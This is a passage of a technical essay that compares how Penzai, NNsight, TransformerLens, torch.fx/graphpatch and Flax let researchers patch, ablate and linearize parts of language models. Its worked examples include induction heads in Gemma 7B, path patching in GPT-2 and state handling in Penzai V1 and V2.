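This is close to what Kramár built for JAX with greenlets. NNsight uses threads, but only one runs at a time, so they can't interfere with each other. The values in the block are real PyTorch tensors, and ordinary `if` statements have worked on them since version 0.5.

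The common task looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel(
    "openai-community/gpt2", attn_implementation="eager", dispatch=True)
dropout = model.transformer.h[5].attn.attn_dropout

with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(prompt):
        recorded = dropout.output.save()
        before = model.lm_head.output.save()

    with tracer.invoke(prompt):
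        weights = dropout.output
        weights[:, 3] = 0
        weights[:, 3, :, 0] = 1
        after = model.lm_head.output.save()
```

Each `invoke` adds a prompt to the batch and accesses only that prompt's rows, so both halves of the experiment run in a single forward pass. `.save()` keeps the values available after the block ends. NNsight uses the model's own tokenizer, which adds no special token for GPT-2, so `after` should match the TransformerLens result up to rounding.

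The code works because GPT-2 happens to pass its attention weights through a dropout module, which does nothing outside training but gives NNsight a place to read and change them. In Hugging Face's Llama code, dropout is a function call, so there is no such module. For these cases NNsight has `.source`, which gives access to the individual operations inside a module's `forward()` method. It is similar to Mishax's source patches, but the researcher picks an operation by name instead of writing out the code to replace. They still have to read the method to know which operation to pick.

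Two prompts in one batch can also exchange activations. For activation patching, the first `invoke` reads the residual stream for the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the second writes it into the Colosseum prompt. A barrier makes the second block wait until the first has read the value. Mishax's `safe_greenlet` doesn't allow two forward passes to alternate this way.

The block looks like normal Python, but within one `invoke` the code has to access modules in the order the model runs them. If it accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, the result is an error or a deadlock, because layer 2 has already run. A loop over all the steps of text generation, written `tracer.iter[:]`, keeps waiting for another step after the model has finished, so NNsight skips any code after the loop and issues only a warning. NNsight calls this a "Critical Footgun" and recommends giving the loop a fixed number of steps or putting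 the later code in a separate `invoke`.

Inconsistent module names are a smaller problem. NNsight keeps each model's own names, so the transformer blocks are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. Dumas's *nnterp* wraps NNsight to give the blocks the same name across architectures, while still running the Hugging Face code.

### Running experiments on someone else's hardware

The `remote=True` in the Llama example sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on its own GPUs. On an ordinary cluster, each researcher reserves machines and loads a separate copy of the model. NDIF runs many people's interventions on one shared copy, so researchers don't have to wait for the weights to load or pay for a GPU that sits idle between experiments. The current package still has this option, and NNsight shows the same trace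 running on a laptop or on NDIF.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that researchers need this because the models they study lag far behind the best ones available. They looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering and hardware limits kept researchers from using them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run.

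The survey can't separate this explanation from others. Some researchers choose small models because these models are easier to understand completely, or to compare their results with earlier work on GPT-2. But for someone who wants to study a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and has one GPU, remote access may determine which library to use. Penzai and Mishax don't come with a comparable service.

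NNsight's developers considered an interface like Penzai's and decided against it. In *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, they say they find context managers easier to use and complex interventions more readable as ordinary PyTorch code. They don't offer a user study, and the common task is short in both libraries. Their argument is more convincing for experiments with many steps, such as reading one layer, passing the result through a sparse autoencoder and writing it to another. An NNsight user can write this from top to bottom in one place, while a Penzai user has to define a layer for each step and pass values between them.

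### The model as a graph: torch.fx and graphpatch

PyTorch has its own way to turn a model into data. `torch.fx` captures a model's code as a graph of operations, which a program can search and edit. `torch.fx.symbolic_trace` does this by running `forward()` on placeholders, much as JAX does. For the small network whose ReLU was missing from the module tree, the graph is, slightly simplified:

```
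x      = placeholder
l0     = call_module    l0(x)
relu   = call_function  torch.relu(l0)
l1     = call_module    l1(relu)
output   l1
```

Here the ReLU has its own entry. A researcher can insert a new operation after it and connect the second linear layer to the result. `torch.fx` then generates Python code for the edited graph, which runs as a normal PyTorch module. This comes closer to Penzai's idea than anything else in PyTorch, and the model didn't need to be written in a special style.

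graphpatch is a library for activation patching built on these graphs. It compiles a model's code into graphs automatically, and users patch a value by giving its name and an operation. In one example, the user gives the name `lm_head.output` and an operation that zeroes the score for the token "Paris". Llama then continues "The Eiffel Tower, located in" with "the heart of the French capital".

The graph is most useful for values that aren't the output of any module. For example, ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, needs the product of two branches inside Llama's feed-forward layer. A plain hook can still get this product by reading the input of the next step, which happens to be a linear layer called `down_proj`. This wouldn't work if the next step were a function call. And if several later steps used the product, changing it would require patching the input of each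 one. In a graph the product is a single entry, so one edit affects everything that depends on it.

Capture doesn't work on all code, however. The placeholders in `symbolic_trace` normally have no values and, unlike JAX tracers, no known shape, so an `if` that tests a value or a shape raises an error. Language-model code often contains such tests, for example to decide how to build an attention mask.

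PyTorch's newer capture method, which `torch.compile` uses, analyzes the Python bytecode and can capture much more code. When it reaches something it can't capture, it ends the graph, runs that part as ordinary Python and starts a new graph afterward. This interruption, called a graph break, does little harm if the goal is speed, but researchers can't patch a value computed during the break through the graph, because the value has no entry in any graph.

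Even a successful capture may leave out what a researcher needs. Like a jaxpr, the captured graph contains only one branch of each `if` and doesn't show what happens inside a fused attention kernel. Its names for the operations inside a module can be as uninformative as a jaxpr's, although the module hierarchy makes a particular operation easier to find.

### Hooks that remove themselves

A common complaint about hooks is that people forget to remove them. In the six-line version of the Llama example, the last line is `handle.remove()`. If the forward pass fails, perhaps because the GPU runs out of memory, Python never reaches that line. When the researcher frees some memory and runs the model again to get a baseline, the hook still sets the three neurons to 10.

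Defenders of hooks reply that a context manager solves this. Python runs a context manager's exit code when a `with` block ends, including when it ends in an error. In TransformerLens, the block looks like this:

```python
with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, attend_to_first)]):
    first = model(prompt_a)
    second = model(prompt_b)
```

The hook applies to both runs and is then removed. `run_with_hooks` does the same for a single run. An NNsight intervention ends with its trace, unless the user creates a lasting one with `edit()`. Plain PyTorch also supports this, because the handle that `register_forward_hook` returns works as a context manager.

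This works well as long as people use it. TransformerLens also has an `add_hook` method for hooks that should last through many runs, as in a training loop. According to TransformerLens, these hooks aren't removed automatically, so the user has to remove them. A hook added with `is_permanent=True` stays in place even after the normal clean-up.

The `with` block controls how long a hook stays on the model, but not which calls use it. Until the block ends, every call to `model` uses the intervention, including calls inside a helper function that the researcher meant to run on the original model. Penzai avoids this confusion because `model` and `patched_model` are separate objects, and a function uses whichever one it receives.

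## Which interventions each approach can express

Most of these libraries can do the common task, so only a harder experiment can show whether any of them can do something the others can't. Johnson claims that editing a model directly allows more kinds of change than hook points do, including some that "cannot be expressed easily with hooks", such as replacing part of a model with a linear approximation.

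The word "easily" is imprecise. One working hook would refute a claim that hooks can't linearize a layer, but how easy the code is to write is partly a matter of taste. It helps to take a long experiment and work out what each step would require in the other approaches.

The best candidate for comparing libraries is the 2024 notebook on induction heads in Gemma 7B, which goes well beyond the attention edit in the common task. Penzai's developers call the analysis exploratory and say they are demonstrating tools, not measuring anything rigorously. Its conclusions about Gemma are therefore tentative, but its experiments are demanding enough for this comparison.

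### Four heads that cover for each other

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to repeat it. To find such heads, the developers gave Gemma the digits 01976954310149754605 twice in a row. They used digits because a model trained on natural text handles uniformly random tokens poorly. During the first copy, Gemma gave the correct digit a probability of about 5–10%, which is no better than guessing. After four digits of the second copy, this rose to about 80–100%.

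Since the string is 20 digits long, a head that copies from it should attend 19 tokens back. The developers recorded the attention weights of all 448 heads (28 blocks of 16), averaged each head's weight at that distance, and kept the ten highest-scoring heads. About six attended sharply to the right token, and the rest attended more diffusely.

They then redirected all ten heads to the first token, as in the common task. Setting the attention weights to zero instead could have produced activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive. The candidate heads already attended to the first token when they had nothing to copy, so it was a natural "off" position. Penzai's *KnockOutAttentionHeads* includes a caution that redirection may work less well for heads that never attend to the first token.

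With the ten heads turned off, Gemma lost most of its ability to copy the digits. It also got worse at other repeated digit strings and somewhat worse at repeated random words. Its performance on other text, such as a list of countries and their capitals, hardly changed, so it probably uses some other mechanism there.

To measure each head separately, the developers took the gradient of the average log-probability of the correct digits with respect to the head mask (1 for on, 0 for redirected). The gradients were small with all ten heads on, but with all ten redirected, the gradient for block 21, head 2 was 1.75. The code scores 18 digits but divides by all 40 positions, so the gradient per scored digit is about 3.9.

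The two starting points disagree because a gradient measures only small changes. As a toy model, suppose that copying works if any one of several heads is on, with a strength of

$$s = 1 - \prod_h (1 - m_h),$$

where $m_h$ is the mask value of head $h$. The gradient with respect to one head is the product of $(1 - m)$ over the others. It is 0 when any other head is fully on, and 1 when they are all off.

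Gemma behaves roughly like this. Turning off just four heads (head 13 in block 20 and heads 1, 2 and 5 in block 21) stops the copying, and turning any one of them back on restores it. These four also had the largest gradients when the developers computed gradients on the ablated model. Someone who computed them only on the intact model would have concluded that no head mattered much.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads copy a name to the output only when researchers knock out the heads that normally do so.

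A researcher can do all of this in PyTorch without an editable model by storing the mask as a tensor that tracks gradients, using it in a hook on each block's attention weights, and calling `backward()`. This also computes all 448 gradients at once.

### Two worlds in one forward pass

Knocking out an attention head removes all of its effects. The head may push the residual stream directly toward the correct digit, or it may pass information to later layers, which then change the prediction. Separating these effects requires path patching, which intervenes on only one route from a component to the output.

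Penzai's developers do this with two copies of the residual stream. Every layer reads from the "indirect" stream, but each layer also runs twice, and the second run writes to the "direct" stream. No layer reads from the direct stream until the final normalization and unembedding. Let $z_l$ and $d_l$ be the two streams before layer $l$, $F_l$ the layer's normal output, and $\tilde{F}_l$ its output with the chosen heads off. Then

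$$z_{l+1} = z_l + F_l(z_l), \qquad d_{l+1} = d_l + \tilde{F}_l(z_l).$$

Both streams start out equal, so after the last layer they differ by

$$d - z = \sum_l \left[\tilde{F}_l(z_l) - F_l(z_l)\right].$$

Every term is zero except in layers with a knocked-out head. The direct stream therefore lacks what those heads write directly to the output, but keeps everything later layers did in response to them.

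The code doesn't build a second set of layers. It adds an axis called `worlds`, of length two, to the input, and Penzai's named axes carry it through the model. At the start of each residual branch, a new layer multiplies the two worlds by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z \\ d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} z \\ z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows are destinations and columns are sources, so both worlds now read the indirect stream. The skip connection runs outside the branch, so each layer's output still goes to its own stream. The head mask also gets a `worlds` axis and turns off the four heads only in the direct world.

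A larger version with four worlds also tests the reverse case, in which the four heads are off for the rest of the model but still write directly to the output. Gemma could predict the digits accurately through either route alone. The indirect route contributed more to the correct digit's logit, its score before the final softmax. The two contributions were only roughly additive. The developers suggest that the final normalization explains part of the discrepancy, and that the head in block 20 may also influence the heads in block 21, an effect that neither version isolates.

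### Linearizing a layer

The indirect route includes everything the later layers do, so the next step was to divide it up. Attention could pass on the copied information through its values, or use its queries and keys to change where it attends. The feed-forward layers are harder to separate because they can respond to the heads' output both linearly and nonlinearly.

To isolate the linear part, take a layer $f$, its input $a$ with the heads off, and its input $b$ with them on. Moving in a straight line from one to the other gives

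$$g(t) = f(a + t(b - a)), \qquad g'(0) = f'(a)(b - a),$$

where $f'(a)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. Continuing at the initial rate until $t = 1$ gives the linearized layer:

$$f(b) \approx f(a) + f'(a)(b - a).$$

Gemma's vectors have 3,072 entries, so the Jacobian for a single position would have more than nine million. `jax.jvp` returns $f(a)$ and the product $f'(a)(b - a)$ without building it:

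```python
def linearized(f, a, b):
    value, change = jax.jvp(f, (a,), (b - a,))
    return value + change
```

Gemma's feed-forward layer multiplies two branches, so the linear approximation omits the interaction between them. If a feature in each branch rises from 1 to 3, the true product rises from 1 to 9, but the approximation gives $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. It includes the effect of each branch changing alone but not the extra $2 \times 2 = 4$ from both changing together.

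Penzai's layer for this, `LinearizeAndAdjust`, can take $a$ and $b$ from different worlds, so one edit covers three cases. If both inputs come from the ablated world, the heads don't affect the layer's output. If $a$ comes from the ablated world and $b$ from the current one, only the linear response is passed on. If both come from the current world, the layer works normally.

The developers restored the routes one after another, using six worlds. They measured the correct digit's logit relative to the average logit of all ten digits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. The table lists the average changes over the second copy.

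| Route restored, in order | Change in logit |
|---|---:|
| Directly to the output | +1.5 |
| Through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
| Through their queries and keys | −0.9 |
| Through feed-forward layers, linear part | +3.7 |
| Through feed-forward layers, nonlinear part | −1.7 |

Later layers seem to amplify the copied digit and then partly suppress it, perhaps because four heads do what one could do. This account is plausible, but the numbers come from one string. They also depend on the order of restoration, since the feed-forward layers might appear less important if the developers had restored them before attention. The linear part is a slope measured with the heads off, where the earlier gradients were also unusually large.

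### What the heads copy, and when

In the last experiments, the developers patched activations between prompts. They added a second prompt that started with 67717010284911166217 and didn't repeat the number. They then ran the repeating prompt with the four heads' value vectors taken from the second prompt. Gemma confidently predicted the second prompt's digits, which could have reached it only through the patch.

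Patching in the other direction worked much less well. When the developers ran the non-repeating prompt with the four heads' attention patterns from the repeating prompt, the model copied only slightly. Patching in the value vectors as well didn't help.

The developers conclude that these induction heads supply the digit when the model copies, but don't determine whether it copies. Later feed-forward layers may block or fail to use the heads' output when the model doesn't detect repetition, which would fit the nonlinear effects in the table. The developers didn't identify the part of the model that detects repetition. They also made a version for Gemma 2B, where the induction heads are in different places, so at least the head numbers don't carry over to other models.

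### Path patching with hooks

Penzai's developers acknowledge that a TransformerLens user could get similar results by saving activations from several runs and swapping them with hooks. Wang and colleagues did this two years before the notebook, when they introduced path patching using Easy-Transformer, the hook-based PyTorch library that became TransformerLens.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It replaces each head's output with that head's output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach the logits only through the residual stream and feed-forward layers, not through other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers have a large effect. Three favor the correct name, and two work against it. The paper then uses the same method to trace which earlier heads influence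 these, and describes a circuit of 26 heads.

In plain PyTorch, the basic experiment takes three forward passes. The code below patches head 3 in the sixth block of GPT-2 small, where each head has 64 entries in the vector that enters the output projection:

```python
from contextlib import ExitStack

projections = [b.attn.c_proj for b in gpt2.transformer.h]
head = slice(3 * 64, 4 * 64)

def run(tokens, hook):
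    with ExitStack() as stack:
        for p in projections:
            stack.enter_context(p.register_forward_pre_hook(hook))
        return gpt2(tokens).logits

clean, other = {}, {}
before = run(tokens, lambda p, args: clean.update({p: args[0]}))
run(other_tokens, lambda p, args: other.update({p: args[0]}))

def patch(p, args):
    mixed = clean[p].clone()
    if p is projections[5]:
        mixed[..., head] = other[p][..., head]
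    return (mixed,)

after = run(tokens, patch)
```

The first two runs save every head's mixed values for two prompts of equal length. The third holds every head except the one under study at its values from the first prompt. The feed-forward layers still respond to the change, as in Wang and colleagues' definition. To match Penzai's stricter direct path, the researcher would freeze the feed-forward outputs too. To study the effect on a later head's query, the researcher would save that query during the third run and insert it in a fourth.

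A hook can also reproduce the two-world method. Put the same prompt in both rows of a batch, with row 0 as the indirect stream and row 1 as the direct one:

```python
def read_indirect(norm, args):
    return (args[0][[0, 0]],)

for block in gpt2.transformer.h:
    block.ln_1.register_forward_pre_hook(read_indirect)
    block.ln_2.register_forward_pre_hook(read_indirect)
```

The index `[0, 0]` has the same effect as the two-by-two matrix. It works because GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream at the start of each branch, in a separate module that the skip connection bypasses. A second hook would turn off the chosen heads in row 1. The procedure needs no saved activations, so the worlds method doesn't depend on Penzai, although Penzai's version of it is very clear.

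Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, had already generalized the idea of copying parts of the computation. They start with a network of two residual layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and give every path its own copy of the input $x$:

$$x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1\bigl(x_3 + f_0(x_4)\bigr).$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Changing only $x_4$ tests the path that goes through both layers. This can express hypotheses that patching a whole component can't, such as "both layers matter, but the second doesn't use the first".

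Each residual layer doubles the number of paths, so Gemma 7B, which has 56 residual layers, has $2^{56}$ paths before its attention heads are separated. No one can run a separate copy for each path, so researchers group the paths and make separate copies only for the distinctions they need to test their hypothesis. Penzai's six worlds are one such grouping.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their hypotheses much more thoroughly than the Gemma notebook did. They studied induction heads in a small attention-only model on 100,000 text samples. On their scale, 100% means the hypothesis reproduces the original model's loss on every token, and 0% means it does no better than treating the induction heads as unimportant. A simple account of how the heads work scored 28.2%, and a first refinement raised this to 48.6%. A similar score would help check the Gemma results, and either PyTorch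 or Penzai could compute it.

### Replacing and linearizing layers in PyTorch

Replacing a layer, which Johnson calls hot-swapping, is easy in PyTorch because submodules are ordinary attributes of the model. Johnson points out that PEFT, a fine-tuning library, already does this when it swaps linear layers for LoRA versions. Arrakis' *Model Surgery* describes a tool that temporarily deletes, reorders or replaces a transformer's layers. Layers can be replaced in JAX too, and Flax's *Model surgery* covers how to do it in NNX. But a plain PyTorch assignment changes the model in place, while Penzai and Equinox return an edited copy.

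Linearization also needs a Jacobian-vector product, and PyTorch has one in `torch.func`. PyTorch's *torch.func.jvp* documents a function that returns the same two results as JAX's version:

```python
from torch.func import jvp

class Linearized(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, layer):
        super().__init__()
        self.layer = layer

    def forward(self, b):
        a = b[[0] * len(b)]          # row 0 is the ablated world
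        value, change = jvp(self.layer, (a,), (b - a,))
        return value + change

for block in gpt2.transformer.h:
    block.mlp = Linearized(block.mlp)
```

Row 0 still gets the exact output, because $b - a$ is zero there. Every other row gets the linear response to its difference from row 0.

An ordinary forward hook could do this too. PyTorch passes the hook the module as well as its input and output, so the hook can call `jvp` on the module's `forward` method and return the result. The module would run normally first, which wastes some computation, but the hook needs only about four lines. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Johnson's claim.

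The claim is stronger when the comparison is with TransformerLens-style hook points. A function attached to a hook point receives a value and some information about its location, but linearization also needs the function that computes the value. The researcher has to get the layer from the model separately and run it again inside the hook. This is possible, but hook points were designed for reading and replacing values.

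`torch.func` has restrictions similar to JAX's. According to PyTorch's *UX Limitations* (2025), a transformed function shouldn't assign to global variables, and it has to return any intermediate value the caller wants to keep. A caching hook inside the linearized layer could therefore save one of PyTorch's wrapped tensors instead of a normal one. Some operations also don't support `jvp` and raise an error. In the code above, these limits apply only to the feed-forward layer, so hooks elsewhere in the model work as usual.

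Both frameworks also have a `linearize` function, which returns a linear approximation that the researcher can apply to many inputs. This would suit an experiment that compares dozens of changes from the same starting point. According to PyTorch's *torch.func.linearize* documentation, `linearize` needs more memory than a single `jvp` and currently evaluates the original function twice.

Linearization can cover a whole model as well as a single layer. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) treats certain parts of the computation as constants when taking the Jacobian. For a given input, the resulting linear map reproduced the final output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce them. Penzai's linearization layer instead estimates how the output changes between two inputs.

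### Possibility and convenience

The staged Gemma experiment should be possible with plain PyTorch hooks and `torch.func`. In Hugging Face's Gemma code, the query, key and value projections are separate modules, so a hook on each can set which world that projection reads from. The softmax is a function call, so it can't take a module hook, but a hook on the output projection can redirect heads using the same method as the Flax interceptor. The linearized feed-forward layers work as described above. The results should match Penzai's, apart from small numerical differences.

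The same is true of most of the JAX tools. An Equinox user can replace a feed-forward layer with one that calls `jax.jvp`. Copying between worlds is less direct. People usually write Equinox models for a single example and use `vmap` to run a batch, so each layer receives only one world. To access the other worlds, the researcher has to name the mapped axis and use a JAX operation such as `jax.lax.all_gather`. With Gemma's reference code, a Flax interceptor can rewire the inputs to the normalization layers, and a source patch can linearize a layer if the patch uses Flax's own version of `jvp`.

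Where a tool can intervene limits what researchers can do. A plain hook works only at module boundaries, Oryx can replace only marked values, and none of the tools can edit an attention matrix that a fused kernel never stores. Johnson's argument is strongest here, because researchers can insert a new layer between almost any two steps of a Penzai model. But they can also intervene at most of those points with NNsight and Mishax, without rewriting the model first.

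Tools that can reach every part of the model an experiment needs to change differ mostly in convenience, though that can still matter a lot. The six-world experiment changes the final normalization, the softmaxes, three inputs to each attention layer and every feed-forward layer. In Penzai, the researcher can print the edited model and check which world each part reads from. The PyTorch version spreads the same information across several hooks and row numbers, and a wrong index could connect the wrong worlds without raising an error.

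Penzai's named axes also help when a researcher wants to run eight prompts through six worlds, because prompts and worlds stay on separate axes. In PyTorch, both usually have to share the batch axis, so the hook code must map each of the 48 rows to its prompt and world.

Code that uses Penzai can be fragile too. The notebook finds the start of each residual branch by assuming the branch is a `Sequential` and taking its first element, and it finds the final normalization by counting back from the end of a list. A model with a different layout would need different selectors. The hook version is probably easier for a single activation patch, especially for someone who already uses PyTorch, but Penzai's advantage grows with the number of simultaneous edits.

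| Task | Penzai | Equinox | Oryx, Flax and Mishax | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a module's output | Insert a layer | Wrap the module with `tree_at` | Flax interceptor | Forward hook |
| Change attention weights | Insert a layer after the softmax | Usually rewrite the attention layer | `plant` at a marked value, or a source patch | Hook point or NNsight; a plain hook only in some models |
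| Get gradients for a head mask | `grad` through the inserted layer | `grad` through the rewritten layer | `grad` through a source patch | `backward()` through a hook |
| Patch a path over several runs | Save and swap values with inserted layers | Save and swap values with replaced modules | `reap`, then `plant` | Caching hooks |
| Run parallel worlds in one pass | Rewiring layer on a named axis | Replaced modules that communicate across `vmap` | Interceptor on the normalization layers | Hooks on the normalization layers |
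| Replace a whole layer | `pz.select` | `tree_at` | Interceptor in Linen, assignment in NNX | Assign a new submodule |
| Linearize a layer | New layer that calls `jvp` | New module that calls `jvp` | Source patch with Flax's `jvp` | New module or hook that calls `torch.func.jvp` |

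## Saved activations, shared weights and compilation

To patch an activation from one run into another, a researcher has to store it between runs. A PyTorch hook can save it in a dictionary. A Penzai layer can't reassign its own fields, and a compiled JAX function normally can't change anything outside itself, so an immutable model needs another place to store it. Text generation has the same problem with the keys and values of earlier tokens. Weights that a model uses in two places cause a related difficulty, because both uses must keep the same values. Penzai replaced its first solution to these problems after about three months.

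### Effects in the first version of Penzai

Penzai's original design, V1, came out in April 2024. Its models were pytrees of plain arrays, as in Equinox, so JAX could transform a whole model directly. But a pytree of arrays has no way to record that two leaves are the same weight. Gemma, for example, uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to unembed them. If the tree contained that matrix twice, JAX would treat the copies as independent. Suppose that, for one weight in the matrix, the embedding contributes 2 to the gradient of the loss and the unembedding contributes 1. The true gradient is 3, but one copy would get 2 and the other 1, so the copies would no longer match after one training step.

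V1 therefore required every parameter to appear exactly once. When several layers shared a weight, an outer object called a handler owned it, and the layers contained placeholders. During a run, the handler temporarily replaced the placeholders with mutable Python objects that could look up the weight. The same system, which Penzai called data effects, took care of state. To record activations, a researcher inserted layers that reported them and wrapped the model in a handler that collected the reports:

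```python
softmaxes = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
reporting_model = softmaxes.insert_after(pz.de.TellIntermediate())
collector = pz.de.CollectingSideOutputs.handling(reporting_model)
output, activations = collector(tokens)
```

`collector` behaves as a pure function to its caller. It returns the activations as ordinary outputs, so they are still available when the function is compiled. V1 was arguably tidier than its replacement for this one purpose.

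Penzai lists several drawbacks of handling shared weights through its effect system. A printed layer showed a lookup instead of its shared weights, which were stored elsewhere in the tree. This was awkward because the library is built around printing a model to see what it does. To edit such a model, users had to detach the handlers, make the change and reattach them. They also had to learn the effect system before using a model with shared weights, even if they never planned to record anything.

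Handlers also made it difficult to use JAX's transformations inside a model. A researcher could compile the whole model with `jax.jit` but had no general way to compile a single block, because the block might contain placeholders that only an outer handler could fill. The same problem affected `jax.remat`, which saves memory by recomputing activations when JAX calculates gradients.

Penzai's V1 package page already included a warning that parameter sharing and mutable state would probably become simpler. According to Penzai's *Releases*, the new design, V2, appeared as an experimental option on June 28, 2024, and became the default in version 0.2.0 on July 26.

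### Mutable variables in an immutable tree

In V2, the layers are still immutable, but the leaves of the tree can be mutable objects called variables. A `Parameter` holds a weight, which an optimizer may change between runs. A `StateVariable` holds something the model changes while it runs. One practical reason for having two types, according to Penzai's *variables*, is that code that compiles a single sublayer can often assume that the parameters stay fixed, even if the state doesn't.

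To share a weight, the model's author now uses the same layer twice. Penzai's example is a network that applies an affine layer, a ReLU, a rescaling by 0.5, and then the same affine layer again. Its tree has five leaves: the weight matrix and bias, the number 0.5, and the same matrix and bias again. Extracting the parameters yields only two distinct ones, the matrix and the bias.

Researchers can edit a shared weight in two ways. Assigning a new `.value` to the `Parameter` changes both uses, in the original model and in every edited copy. Using `pz.select` to replace the `Parameter` in one place changes only that use, so someone could alter Gemma's unembedding without changing its embedding. The replacement needs its own label, because Penzai raises an error if two different variables have the same label.

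Penzai also keeps key-value caches in variables, but sharing them can cause problems. If a researcher converts a model to `KVCachingAttention` and then inserts an intervention, the original and the edited copy share a cache. Generating tokens with one and then the other would mix their keys and values. Inserting the intervention first and then converting each version separately is safer, because each version gets its own cache.

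A cache also keeps results computed under earlier intervention settings. If a researcher switches off a head in block 5 after the model has read the prompt, the later blocks still use the prompt keys and values that they computed with the head on. This happens in any framework, even if the model is immutable.

### From an assignment to a pure function

The `Record` layer in the common task kept only the latest value. Penzai's guide has a version that keeps all of them:

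```python
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class SaveIntermediate(pz.nn.Layer):
    saved: pz.StateVariable

    def __call__(self, x, **side):
        self.saved.value = self.saved.value + [x]
        return x

log = pz.StateVariable(value=[], label="log")
saving_model = spot.insert_after(SaveIntermediate(log))
```

Here `spot` is the softmax in the sixth block, as before. An ordinary call to `saving_model` adds one array to `log.value`. `jax.jit` doesn't accept variables, however, so a compiled run takes a few more lines:

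```python
frozen = pz.freeze_params(saving_model)
skeleton, state = pz.unbind_state_vars(frozen, freeze=True)

@jax.jit
def run(skeleton, state, tokens):
    return skeleton.stateless_call(state, tokens)

output, new_state = run(skeleton, state, tokens)
```

The value passes through these stages:

1. `freeze_params` turns each `Parameter` into a read-only value that JAX can handle as a pytree.
2. `unbind_state_vars` takes the log out of the model and leaves a labeled slot in its place. With `freeze=True`, it returns the log's contents as a pytree too.
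3. `stateless_call` makes a temporary mutable copy of the log, puts it in the slot and runs the model, which appends to the copy.
4. `stateless_call` then takes the copy out, freezes it, and returns it along with the output.

As Penzai's *Layer* specifies, the original variable doesn't change. The recorded weights are in `new_state[0].value`. They are actual values instead of placeholders because the compiled function returned them as an output. Whoever writes the layer only has to write an assignment.

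`pz.variable_jit` automates the procedure and copies the new values back into the original variables:

```python
run = pz.variable_jit(lambda model, x: model(x))
output = run(saving_model, tokens)
```

Penzai's *variable_jit* doesn't allow a function to use variables from outside its arguments, so the model has to be passed as an argument. The wrapper also leaves the distribution of variables across accelerators to JAX, so researchers who need to control it have to write the longer version.

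Unless the user empties the log between calls, its growing list makes JAX recompile the model on every call to `run`. JAX treats the length of a list as part of a pytree's structure, and a new structure requires a new trace. `Record` avoids most of this recompilation. Its container starts as `None` and holds an array after the first run, so the second call needs a new trace, but later calls with prompts of the same length don't.

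`saving_all_intermediates` inserts a recorder before and after every sublayer, which is useful for a quick look at a small model. Penzai's *save_intermediates* warns that this can use a lot of memory on large models and suggests recording only the shapes when those are enough.

V2 can also compile part of a model. Applying `jax.jit` directly to a model produces a function that `pz.select` can't search inside, according to the V1 version of Penzai's *jit_wrapper*. The `Jitted` wrapper keeps the layers inside it searchable. In V1 it worked only on pure layers, but in V2 the compiled block can also contain mutable variables.

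### Flax's temporary buffers

In Flax NNX, `sow` used to attach a recorded value to the module during the run, and the value stayed there until the researcher removed it with `nnx.pop`. The newer `nnx.capture` uses buffers that exist only during one call. According to Flax, `capture` first gives every module an attribute named `__captures__`, containing an empty dictionary for each type of value the researcher asked for. When a `sow` call runs, Flax writes the value into the matching dictionary. After the run, Flax removes the buffers and returns their contents. If a method runs twice in one pass, the result contains both values in order.

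A researcher therefore can't mistake an activation from an earlier run for a new one, which is easy to do with a Penzai log that nobody has emptied. Penzai's variables are the more natural design for values that should persist between runs, such as a cache, and Flax keeps such state in variables too.

*Tree Mode NNX* (Garcia and Anklesaria, 2026) explains why `sow` had to change. NNX modules could form any graph of Python objects, and Flax passed every change in that graph through JAX's transformations. This went beyond what JAX offers, and the Flax team found that it made code more complex and harder to reason about. They proposed treating modules as plain trees in which only variables can change. The old `sow` changed the model's structure during a run, which this design doesn't allow.

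Penzai began with a pure tree and added mutable variables, while Flax began with general objects and is moving toward a tree with mutable variables. The two teams have come to much the same compromise from different starting points, which is decent evidence that it is a good one for JAX. Unlike Penzai, Flax's tree mode doesn't allow the same variable in two places. Flax's older graph mode does allow this and is listed as the default, but a proposal would make tree mode the default for new projects. Models with tied embeddings would then need graph mode turned back on.

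### Recording inside `vmap` and loops

Under `jax.vmap`, the model's code runs as if on a single example, so a recorder gets one placeholder that represents the whole batch. Turning this placeholder into a usable array requires specifying where the batch axis should go. In *How to extract intermediate values from "underneath" vmap*, a Flax Linen user wants the activations of an attention layer wrapped in `nn.vmap`. The accepted answer adds `'intermediates': 0` to the wrapper's settings, which makes the batch axis the first axis of the recorded values.

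The array of zeros that Flax's `perturb` adds to an activation needs the same care. Flax's example uses a batch of three inputs with four numbers each. The researcher has to create the zeros in a preliminary run under a matching `vmap`, so that they have shape 3 × 4. A preliminary run on one example would give only four zeros, with no batch axis for `vmap` to split in the second run.

Loops raise a different problem, because JAX traces the body once however many times it will run. A value that escapes from the body is a placeholder for every iteration at once. `jax.lax.scan` has a proper exit for such values. Haliax's *Scan and Fold* shows roughly what it does, as ordinary Python:

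```python
def scan(body, carry, blocks):
    outputs = []
    for block in blocks:
        carry, out = body(carry, block)
        outputs.append(out)
    return carry, np.stack(outputs)
```

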